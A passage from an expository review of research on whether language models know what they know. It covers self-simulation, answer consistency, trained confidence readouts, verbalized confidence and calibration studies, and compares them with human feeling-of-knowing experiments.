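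- *Changed prompts.* *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's. The outsider did as well as the target in both directions.
- *Reinforcement learning.* Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used it to improve models' predictions about themselves. Their tests across models suggest that the improvement may not come from privileged access.

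Binder and colleagues propose a mechanism they call self-simulation, which may explain why the advantage appears on some tasks but not others. The model would first compute internally what it would write, such as "Fuji", and then work out a property of it, such as its second character. A model could do this for a single word but not for a whole story, because the later words depend on the earlier ones. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would involve privileged access, but they do not accept that the model would be monitoring its own states, since it would just be running its ordinary computation and using the result.

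Self-simulation is less useful for predicting correctness. A model that can compute that it would write "Fuji" has enough information to name the second character, but after computing that it would answer "Sydney", it still has to judge whether Sydney is right. Binder and colleagues note that the model has no direct access to the truth. They suggest that it could instead use the probability it gives to its own answer, reporting 80% confidence in an answer with a probability of 80%.

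## Using the model's own likely answers as evidence

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could report the probability it gives to its own answer, which is another possible source of confidence. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model might give 95% of its probability to "Canberra", while another might split it evenly between "Canberra" and "Sydney". The second model has reason to be less confident, even though the question is the same. No human text records how a particular model divides its probability, so confidence based on this would be specific to the model. But it would not amount to knowing that the answer is right, because a model that gave 95% to "Sydney" would be just as confident as the one that gave 95% to "Canberra".

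### Measuring answer consistency

Answer consistency is how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. Yax and colleagues measure it on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probability for each option can be read directly. With $M$ options and probability $p_j$ on option $j$, the consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j.$$

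$H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is largest, at $\log M$, when all options are equally likely, so $C$ runs from 0 in that case to 1 when the model gives all the probability to one option. Yax and colleagues define accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the correct option.

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D, if A is correct | Accuracy | Consistency |
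|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The formula does not depend on which option is correct, so a model that firmly chooses A and one that firmly chooses B have the same consistency. How well consistency predicts accuracy therefore depends on the model. If a model's firm answers are usually right, consistency and accuracy mostly agree. But if a model is completely firm in its choice on every question, its consistency is always 1 and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

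### Ten models trained to predict their accuracy

Yax and colleagues had ten open models answer questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic without writing out any reasoning. They then trained a small set of added weights and a linear readout to predict each model's accuracy from the question and its options alone. The added weights left the network unable to answer questions, so the readout was predicting the original model's accuracy. The researchers tested it on whole topics kept out of training, such as ophthalmology, physiology and skin in medicine.

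Before training, the percentages that the models wrote had almost no correlation with their accuracy, at 0.04 on average. After training, the correlation between the readout from their activations and accuracy was 0.73. An untrained readout gives arbitrary numbers, so there was no readout from before training to compare with. We therefore can't tell from this increase how much training would have improved the written percentages.

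Yax and colleagues then asked what the readout had learned. The table shows how two readouts from one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlate with accuracy and with consistency. One readout is at the end of the network and the other is halfway through.

| Test questions | Position of the readout | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | End | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Medicine | Middle | 0.76 | 0.88 |
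| Arithmetic | End | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic | Middle | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On medical questions, the readout followed the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy, although training had rewarded it only for predicting accuracy. A plot of the readout's confidence against the model's accuracy is U-shaped. If the model gives 97% probability to the wrong option on a question about the eye, its accuracy on that question is about 1%, but the readout's confidence is high because the model is consistent. Confidence is also high on questions the model reliably gets right, and lower in between, where the model is undecided.

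The readout never predicted an accuracy below 25%, which is chance with four options. We would expect this from a predictor that used only consistency. When consistency is zero, accuracy is exactly 25%. At higher levels, the best prediction is the model's average accuracy at that level, which is above 25% as long as its favorite option is right more often than chance. To predict an accuracy as low as 1%, the readout would need some evidence that the favorite option was wrong.

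On arithmetic, the readout at the end of the network predicted accuracy almost perfectly, even when the model was consistently wrong. But the test problems, multiplications by a single digit, closely resembled the additions, subtractions and harder multiplications in the training set, so the readout could have learned how the model's accuracy depended on the operation and the size of the numbers. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained readouts on academic and medical questions, the readouts again tracked the consistency of the model's answers. Readouts trained on academic or medical questions tracked consistency on every subject, including arithmetic.

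Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency "first-person" metacognition because it uses the model's own beliefs about the options. They compare tracking accuracy to "third-person" metacognition, since an observer could also learn from past results which topics a model is good at. The first-person signal appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, while the third-person signal appeared later and worked only on questions similar to the training data.

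The activations at the end of a network determine its output probabilities, so a readout there might track consistency trivially. The researchers therefore retrained everything with the readout in the middle. The readout still tracked consistency on medical questions, but it lost most of its ability to track accuracy on arithmetic. The retraining also changed the layers below the readout, so the result doesn't show that an unmodified model has computed its consistency by that point.

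The experiment also doesn't establish that the readout used information available only to the model. It included no outside predictor for comparison, and one might have predicted much of the same pattern, because different models are uncertain about many of the same questions and make many of the same mistakes.

Still, consistency could explain the small self-advantage that Kadavath et al. and Ashuach et al. found on questions where two models disagreed. If a model tends to answer more consistently when it is right than when it is wrong, its confidence will be higher, on average, on the disputed questions it gets right, even if it has no other sense of which answers are correct.

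### Solving the problem to find out

A model can also learn how it would answer by working on the question in writing. Moran and Whiting found almost no self-knowledge specific to individual models, with one apparent exception that they traced to such written work. The exception came from 500 competition mathematics problems, where the average tau was 0.072 and the more confident of two models was somewhat more likely to do better, even when their overall accuracy was similar.

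When asked whether they could solve a problem, models trained to reason step by step often solved it in their explanation and then judged their ability by the result. Moran and Whiting built a simple detector for such attempts. It counts an explanation as an attempt if it has at least three of five signs: phrases such as "which gives", mathematical notation, words for operations such as substituting, numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. They had no independent labels to test the detector against, but they checked a sample of its decisions by hand.

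The effect came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training (median tau 0.129). Pairs in which both models or neither had it showed no significant effect. Moran and Whiting conclude that the reasoning models were computing rather than introspecting. In a mixed pair, the model that has tried the problem has evidence that the other lacks.

This explanation fits the mixed pairs better than the pairs of reasoning models. If one reasoning model solves a problem in its explanation and the other gets stuck, the one that solved it should be more confident and more often right, which would make tau positive. But nearly all the models were overconfident on these problems, so perhaps they usually said yes even when they got stuck.

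Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tracked such judgments over the course of an attempt. They had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to competition mathematics problems, then gave it longer and longer opening portions of each solution and asked each time, "Can you solve this problem correctly?" The score at each point was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

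As more of the solution became visible, the average score moved toward 1 on problems where the model's final judgment was "yes" and toward 0 where it was "no". The score also predicted that final judgment better, but this was almost inevitable because by the end the two come from nearly the same text. Fu and colleagues did not check the scores against whether the solutions were correct. The experiment therefore shows that attempting a problem makes the model's judgment more definite, but a fluent wrong solution could have the same effect as a correct one.

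### Confidence before and after an attempt

Even an ideal model's confidence should differ before and after an attempt, because the first estimate is of its chance of solving the problem and the second is of whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a certain problem half the time. Its best estimate in advance is 50% for every attempt, whether that attempt will succeed or fail. Afterward, the model may have noticed a slip in one attempt and checked the result of another, so it could report 10% for the first and 90% for the second.

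In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state both kinds of confidence. The target for the advance estimate was the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same problem, much like P(IK), and the target for the later estimate was whether the model's given answer was right. They also trained models to give only one estimate, and tested them on mathematics problems with numerical answers.

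| When the model states its only estimate | AUROC, 7-billion-parameter model | AUROC, 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.681 | 0.508 |
| After answering, across three training methods | 0.753 to 0.793 | 0.787 to 0.811 |

The comparison probably makes advance estimates look worse than they need to be. The larger model's estimates were nearly constant, which gave it a low calibration error but almost no discrimination. Finlay and colleagues found that their own method's advance estimates also collapsed to a few values unless they trained them separately first. With that fix, the smaller model's confidence on three other tests moved slightly in the right direction from before reasoning to after answering, rising by about five percentage points on average when the answer was right and falling by about four when it was wrong.

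### Whether more reasoning improves confidence

Trying to answer first seems to help even on factual questions, where there is little to calculate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated confidence of six reasoning models with that of their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on all three of calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published figures for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one out still gives 27 of 30.

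Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right, compared with 64% for its non-reasoning counterpart, but it had a higher AUROC (0.721 vs. 0.643).

In one example, a model settled on "Cleisthenes", the correct answer to a question about ancient Athens, and kept to it throughout its reasoning. Its confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes had also created the Council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues removed different parts from the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it again for an answer and its confidence. The results on TriviaQA were:

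| Reasoning available to the model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No explicit assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering other answers mattered more than reasoning about confidence itself. This may be because alternatives such as Pericles put some of the model's uncertainty into the text, where it can affect the stated confidence. But text without alternatives also sounds more certain, so the model may have been responding to its wording much as another reader would.

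Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, are more pessimistic. The four reasoning models they tested were typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The researchers also varied how much two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, reasoned before answering. On graduate-level science questions, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it barely improved accuracy, while calibration error rose and the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

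The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared models that reason at length with models that don't, and also found that forcing a model to keep reasoning did not reliably improve its calibration further. Mei and colleagues scored calibration but not discrimination, so the models' confidence could have risen on all the SimpleQA questions and still separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as before. Extra reasoning about a fact the model never learned may mostly produce more arguments for its first guess.

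Long reasoning can be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. The lower confidence could be based on how the attempt went. But harder questions also tend to need longer reasoning, and a model could have detected their difficulty from the start.

### Does trying count as self-knowledge?

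Moran and Whiting's definition of self-knowledge rules out attempting the question, so solving a problem to find out whether one can solve it doesn't count, however accurate the resulting estimate.

One argument for excluding such estimates is that an outsider can often make them too. Mei and colleagues gave a model's written reasoning to a fresh session and asked it to find flaws and estimate the chance that the answer was right. In one case, a model had dated a sculpture commission to 1961 with 75% confidence. The reviewing session lowered this to 20% because the reasoning relied on biographical guesses, and the correct year was in fact 1969. These reviews improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reviewing session had no access to the activations behind the original answer, so it had to rely on external evidence, like the sleeper in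 Song and colleagues' example who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer.

In practice, an advance estimate is useful because it can save the work of an attempt. If a model has to work through a problem to decide whether to attempt it, most of that benefit is lost.

A model's attempt at an answer, however, reflects what that model can do now, which human writing doesn't record. People often find out whether they remember a name by trying to recall it, and we don't usually take this to mean they lack self-knowledge. Yax and colleagues add that no thinker can compare its beliefs directly with the truth. They cite evidence that people's confidence in what they perceive also follows their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

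Moran and Whiting's condition is also easier to apply to mathematics than to memory. Judging a competition problem is clearly a different activity from solving it. But when a question asks for a single fact, answering it consists mostly of computing the probabilities of the possible answers, so a report based on those probabilities would be a kind of silent attempt. The thermometer objection would not apply, because the report would not depend on text that an outsider could read. It is unclear, however, whether the model would have exercised the ability in question.

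A model that can answer questions, and whose confidence depends on how its answers come out, could report fairly accurately on what it knows without copying the report from anyone or having a separate sense of its own knowledge. Whether we call this self-knowledge matters less for the argument about human writing.

A model that judges what it knows from its own likely answers would do worst on mistakes it firmly believes, though writing out an attempt may expose some of them. In mathematics, it can substitute a solution back into the equation and find that it fails. But a model that firmly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia can only compare that belief with other things it remembers, such as that Parliament House is in Canberra.

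## How people judge whether they know something

People often feel that they know a name even though they can't recall it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing, which is a judgment, made before recall succeeds, that one knows the answer or could recognize it. Research on how accurate these feelings are and what produces them can help us avoid holding models to a standard that people don't meet. If people also infer what they know from clues, then a model's reliance on inference isn't by itself a reason to distrust its reports.

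The usual procedure comes from *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965). People try to recall the answer to a question. If they fail, they judge whether they would recognize it, then take a recognition test. In two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found that the judgments predicted fairly well which answers people would recognize.

### Three ways to predict one person's memory

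Hart's result, like a high AUROC for a model, might only show that people knew which questions were easy. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) tested this with 168 students. Each student answered general-information questions, such as "What is the capital of Chile?", until they had missed at least 12. They then compared the missed questions in pairs, choosing the one whose answer they thought they were more likely to recognize. These choices gave a ranking of the questions for each student.

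The students then took a test on the missed questions. Two groups picked the answers from four or eight options, a third relearned the answers after seeing each for one second, and a fourth tried to identify the answers as they flashed briefly on a screen. The researchers compared three predictors of each student's results:

- the student's own ranking
- the average feeling of knowing among other people who had failed to recall the same answers
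- base-rate difficulty, the share of other people who had recalled the answer

They scored the predictors with a rank correlation called gamma. Among the pairs of questions on which a student's results differed, suppose a predictor puts $C$ pairs in the right order and $D$ in the wrong order. Then

$$G = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect order. The share of pairs in the right order is $(G+1)/2$, which is comparable to AUROC except that gamma ignores ties.

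| Predictor | Mean gamma | Equivalent share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate difficulty | 0.38 | 69% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

Base-rate difficulty was the best predictor. It was clearly more accurate than the students' own feelings on the two multiple-choice tests and equally accurate on relearning. Inconsistent choices don't seem to explain why the students' feelings predicted less well. When the researchers repeated some of the comparisons, students made the same choice 83% of the time, and they mostly changed their minds about questions they had ranked next to each other.

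The students did still have some knowledge of their own memories. Nelson and colleagues picked out pairs of questions that were about equally hard for people in general, but where the student recognized one answer and not the other. On these pairs, the students' own feelings predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for base-rate difficulty. This is the human counterpart of model-specific knowledge, and it appeared only when the researchers controlled for shared difficulty.

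Students' own feelings about whether they knew something predicted their results better than the group's average feeling did. But their feelings were more similar to other people's feelings (gamma 0.41) than to their own later results (0.28). In the similar test on models, the average of many models' self-judgments predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success better than Haiku's own self-judgments did.

The design probably understates how well people judge what they know, because it leaves out every question a student answered correctly. A student who has just answered "Santiago" has a very good reason to expect to recognize it. Moran and Whiting's models, by contrast, judged both easy and hard questions.

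### Reading memory or drawing an inference

Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) compares the monitor in this direct-access account to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk so that a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned.

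Koriat's accessibility model proposes instead that people have no such directory. They try to recall the answer, and the attempt brings up fragments and associations even when it fails. The more that comes to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling of knowing. In this model, people can't directly tell whether the fragments are right, so wrong fragments should strengthen the feeling too. A monitor that detected the correct answer should not be affected by wrong fragments in this way.

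Earlier studies couldn't separate the accounts because they counted only the correct fragments. To separate them, Koriat had 30 students memorize strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. The students saw each string for one second, then named the colors of words on a screen for 18 seconds. They then reported as many letters as they could remember, rated their chance of recognizing the string, and tried to pick it out from eight options. Students lost all their points for a string if they reported a wrong letter, which discouraged guessing.

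| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average rated chance of recognition | Strings recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

The ratings rose with the number of letters students reported. Among strings with the same number of correct letters, reporting more wrong letters generally went with a higher rating but worse recognition. In two cases, a student reported all four letters of the previous string instead of the current one, and the ratings in those cases averaged 90%.

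The ratings were nevertheless accurate overall because about 89% of the reported letters were correct. People who rely only on the number of letters they recall will usually be right if most of those letters are correct. Koriat (1995) describes the accuracy of people's knowledge about their knowledge as a by-product of the accuracy of the knowledge itself.

The ratings were also somewhat sensitive to whether the letters were correct, which could be taken as evidence for a monitor. Koriat explains this by ease of recall. In a second experiment, correct letters came to mind faster than wrong ones, and faster recall went with higher ratings. The experiments show that people could predict their memory fairly well without a monitor, though they don't prove that people have none. They also used meaningless letters so that students couldn't reason about whether a fragment was plausible. With real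 facts, people can also reason about plausibility.

If the accessibility model is right, the feeling of knowing should mislead people when most of what comes to mind is wrong. Koriat had found a similar pattern in the 1970s, when people matched pairs of opposites in English with their translations in unrelated languages. Stronger feelings of knowing went with more accurate matches on items people mostly got right, but less accurate matches on items they mostly got wrong. Yax and colleagues' trained readouts likewise gave high confidence to a model's consistent wrong answers.

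### Cues in the question and cues from recall

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, applied the same idea to people who study pairs of words and predict whether they will later recall the second word when they see the first. In this cue-utilization account, people base their predictions on three kinds of cue. Intrinsic cues are properties of the material, such as how closely the two words are related. Extrinsic cues are conditions of study, such as how often the pair appeared. Mnemonic cues come from the learner's processing, such as how easily the second word comes to mind.

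When people judge whether they know a fact, the main distinction is between question cues and retrieval cues. A question cue is anything a reader could find in the question, such as its topic or how obscure its subject seems. A retrieval cue comes from the person's own attempt to recall the answer. If someone is asked for the capital of Australia, the thought that people usually know capital cities is a question cue. A sense that the name begins with C and the speed with which "Sydney" comes to mind are retrieval cues.

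Question cues explain why one person's predictions can match another person's recall moderately well. Retrieval cues are more personal. In Koriat's experiments, repeated practice with the same word pairs made people better at separating the pairs they would recall from those they wouldn't, though it also made them more underconfident. Koriat attributes the improvement to people relying less on the properties of the pairs and more on mnemonic cues.

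Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) describe ease of retrieval as a cue that is often valid but can lead people to the wrong prediction. The prediction's accuracy depends partly on whether people can make an informative attempt at recall before they judge.

Familiarity falls between the two kinds of cue because the words are in the question for anyone to read, but how familiar they seem depends on the reader's memory. Koriat's 1993 paper discusses experiments in which seeing words from a question in advance strengthened people's feeling of knowing, while seeing the answer in advance did not. A familiar name doesn't guarantee that the person knows the particular fact. People's own memories can also mislead them, as when someone feels that they know the capital of Sweden because they can recall the capital of Denmark.

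### Learners and observers

If learners' judgments depend on retrieval cues and other products of their own effort, an observer who sees the same material should judge differently. In one experiment in *Metacognition and mindreading* (Koriat and Ackerman, 2010), 50 students studied random pairs of Hebrew words and also watched a video of another student studying, with each pair shown below the video. Half studied first and half watched first. After each pair, they rated the chance that they, or the student in the video, would recall it.

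The participants studied for as long as they liked. In the video, the researchers had randomly set each study time to 5 or 10 seconds.

| Who made the prediction | Average rating after short study | Average rating after long study |
|---|---|---|
| Learners, about themselves | 64.5% | 54.9% |
| Observers who had not studied first | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| Observers who had studied first | 60.9% | 56.8% |

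The figures for learners come from those who studied first. They were less confident about pairs that had taken them longer, presumably because the extra time reflected more effort. Observers who hadn't studied first didn't make this connection, although they saw both the words and the time. Observers who had studied first leaned the same way as learners, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Learners seem to have used their effort without realizing it, since all 50 participants said they had judged their own chances by how related the words were.

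This experiment shows that learners and observers used different cues, but it can't show who was more accurate, because the study times in the video were artificial. Study time was also a poor guide to recall for the learners here. They recalled 48% of the pairs they had studied briefly and 47% of those they had studied longer. In an earlier experiment, where some pairs were much easier than others, the figures were 83% and 72%.

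In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) had 106 people try to answer general-information questions and predict which of the missed answers they would recognize. An observer who had watched each person's attempts and a judge who knew almost nothing about the person made the same predictions. The people themselves were the most accurate, followed by the observers and then the judges. Visible signs, such as how long the person took to give up and how plausible a wrong answer was, helped the observers, but the people themselves evidently had further information that didn't show in their behavior.

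### A milder standard for models

These findings suggest that people can rely on cues and still be reporting on their own knowledge. Someone who can't recall a name but has a sense of its first letter is making an inference that depends on what they have retained. A person with a different memory would get a different cue from the same question. The argument about human writing depends on whether the cues come from the judge's own memory. A model could meet that standard without a directory of its stored facts.

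Nelson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of privileged access. It can mean information about oneself that others don't happen to have, or information that others couldn't have, such as how a pain feels. They use the first, weaker meaning, which is also enough for the argument about human writing. Song and colleagues' definition is stricter, and people might often fail it. Finding out how many others recalled an answer takes a survey, but looking up the figures afterwards takes very little computation. On the multiple-choice tests, those figures predicted students' results better than the students did. The students' predictions were better only where the questions were about equally hard.

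A skeptic about models can accept the milder standard and still argue that a model relying only on cues in the question fails it. A student who ranked questions only by how hard most people find them would fail it too. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that many models' yes-or-no judgments relied mostly on such cues. The skeptic's argument is weaker against the trained readouts that followed a model's answer consistency, because that consistency comes from the model's own attempt to answer.

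## Confidence stated in words and percentages

Someone who says they are 90% sure of a name may be going by how easily it came to mind, or may just be using a common phrase for being fairly certain. Similarly, a language model's "90%" could depend on what the model has retained, or it could be the number people most often write in such a sentence.

### Early results

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. Imitating people's uncertainty would not have worked well here because GPT-3's strengths differed from theirs. It beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at problems like $2 \times 3 \times 7$.

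The researchers sorted the problems into narrow types, for example by operation and number of digits, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type. They then finetuned it to state that accuracy as its confidence in each answer to a problem of that type. They trained it on addition and subtraction and tested it on other kinds of problem. On questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training problems. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153.

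GPT-3 did not rely on the ordinary meaning of confidence words. When Lin and colleagues replaced a scale running from "lowest" to "highest" with the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", training worked very slightly better. These names don't ordinarily express confidence, so the model must have learned what they meant from the record of its own accuracy.

But that record contained only averages. An easy problem like $10 \times 10$ could get a low label because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications. The model could therefore have learned only which types of problem it usually got right. In a separate comparison, a simple classifier that used only the operation, the number of digits and the number format nearly matched GPT-3 on the questions with several answers (0.297 against GPT-3's 0.290). It did clearly worse on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127), so these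 features don't explain everything GPT-3 learned.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that some chat models could state fairly well-calibrated confidence without being trained to do so. Many companies did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. To measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, they calculated accuracy on only a model's most confident answers, then averaged it over all possible cutoffs.

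| Model and questions | Calibration error, sampled | Calibration error, stated | Discrimination, sampled | Discrimination, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1, trivia | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| ChatGPT, science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.752 | 0.744 |

The stated percentages were closer to the models' accuracy, but they mostly did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses, each with its own probability, had a similar effect. On science questions, it reduced the calibration error from 0.234 to 0.065 but raised discrimination only from 0.744 to 0.763.

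Tian and colleagues also had models choose phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", and converted the phrases to percentages using a survey of 123 people. When they instead used each phrase's measured accuracy, GPT-4's calibration error on questions about common misconceptions fell from 0.241 to 0.082. GPT-4's phrases therefore did not match the frequencies people associate with them.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) got worse results on tasks that included mathematics, law and ethics. Most of the stated percentages were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, which the researchers took as a sign that models might be imitating how people talk about confidence. Round numbers are weak evidence of this, since a model could also round a real estimate. The AUROCs are more informative, averaging 0.513 for GPT-3 and 0.627 for GPT-4, where 0.5 is chance.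 When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on school math problems, it got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was therefore only 0.064, even though its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

On the same problems, agreement among five GPT-3.5 answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.548 for the model's stated confidence. GPT-3.5's answers varied more when they were wrong, but the percentages it wrote barely reflected this.

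### Tracing confidence to training examples

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of stated confidence in the training data. Their method, TracVC, requires access to that data, so they mainly studied the open OLMo models. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and then states the probability that its answer is right.
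2. A word search finds ten training examples that resemble the question and answer, and ten that resemble the request for a probability and the number the model gave. If the question is who escaped from Alcatraz, the content examples might describe the prison, while the confidence examples might only share the word "confidence".
3. The researchers estimate how much each example influenced the model's output.
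4. They compare every content example with every confidence example and count how often each kind has more influence.

The third step uses gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text shows how changing the model's parameters would change that loss. If the gradients for two texts point in similar directions, training on one should also make the other more likely. With $g_d$ for the gradient on a training example and $g_t$ for the gradient on the test question, answer, request and stated confidence together, the estimated influence is the cosine of the angle between them:

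$$\psi = \frac{g_d \cdot g_t}{\|g_d\|\,\|g_t\|}.$$

Xia and colleagues calculate the ratio of comparisons won by content examples to those won by confidence examples. A ratio above 1 means that content examples usually had more influence.

| Model | Ratio, pretraining data | Ratio, post-training data | Ratio, all data | Share won by content, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
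| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |

By this measure, generic confidence language had more influence on OLMo2-13B, and text about the question had more influence on the two smaller models. The differences are moderate, and a comparison with only one larger model can't establish that size caused them. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

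One of their checks raises doubts about what the ratio measures. When they left the stated confidence out of the test text, the ratios hardly changed, at 0.75, 1.17 and 1.41. They take this as evidence that the method is robust. But it could also mean that the ratio mostly reflects what makes the question and the request likely, and shows little about why the model wrote "90%" instead of "60%".

A high ratio would not establish self-knowledge either. An article about Alcatraz could raise a model's confidence by teaching it the answer or by making the topic seem familiar. Text about how to express a probability also has a legitimate influence, since a model has to learn the format from some text.

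### How confident current models are

Small models often state nearly the same confidence for every question. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of their confidence ratings were 95% or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50%. The AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, where 0.5 is chance. The models' average confidence was lower on harder questions, with a correlation of 0.50, so the small variation in their ratings partly reflected how difficult the questions were across models.

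These results come from one short prompt, and a different one might improve them. Results were worse with a second prompt, which asked for one of ten confidence categories. Six of the models mostly stopped answering the questions properly, and accuracy fell below 5% for five of them.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest Gemma model tested, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's eight models averaged 0.777, Google's seven Gemini models 0.693, and its five Gemma models 0.573. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649. Cacioli ran the models in March and April 2026, so the comparison doesn't include newer frontier models.

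Small details of the procedure can change such figures a lot. The atlas first gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B an AUROC of 0.530. The program that read the responses filled in 50% whenever it found no stated confidence, which happened on 980 of the 1,500 questions. Without those values, the AUROC was 0.800. How models report confidence matters too. Twenty of the models also took a test in which they kept or withdrew each answer, and their AUROCs on that test did not correlate with those in the atlas.

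AUROC can improve because a model makes fewer confident mistakes, even if it is no less confident in the ones it still makes. AUROC rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had missed with at least 70% confidence, but its confidence on the rest was only 2.7 percentage points lower than the older model's.

Cacioli thinks the increase from 0.708 in Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 in Opus 4.5 reflects better self-monitoring, because confidence in the remaining mistakes fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. But confidence fell by about as much, from 85.7% to 77.9%, on the questions that Opus 4.1 confidently missed and Opus 4.5 got right. So Opus 4.5 may simply have become more cautious about hard questions.

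Frontier models are not always overconfident. Park and colleagues asked three of them trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Their published figures imply the following rates:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Said yes, all questions | Said yes, when right | Said yes, when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 93% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 97% | 88% |
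| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 84% | 53% |

GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash overstated how many questions they could answer correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 understated it. All three claimed to know the answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong, but they still claimed to know it for more than half of the questions they got wrong.

Scale AI calculates a calibration error from the confidence that models state in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. This error alone doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

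### Why training can raise confidence

Part of the overconfidence comes from turning a base model into an assistant. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests. Stated confidence rose in every model on every test, without a matching improvement in accuracy. On one set of science questions, a Llama model was right 82.2% of the time both before and after tuning, but its stated confidence was higher after.

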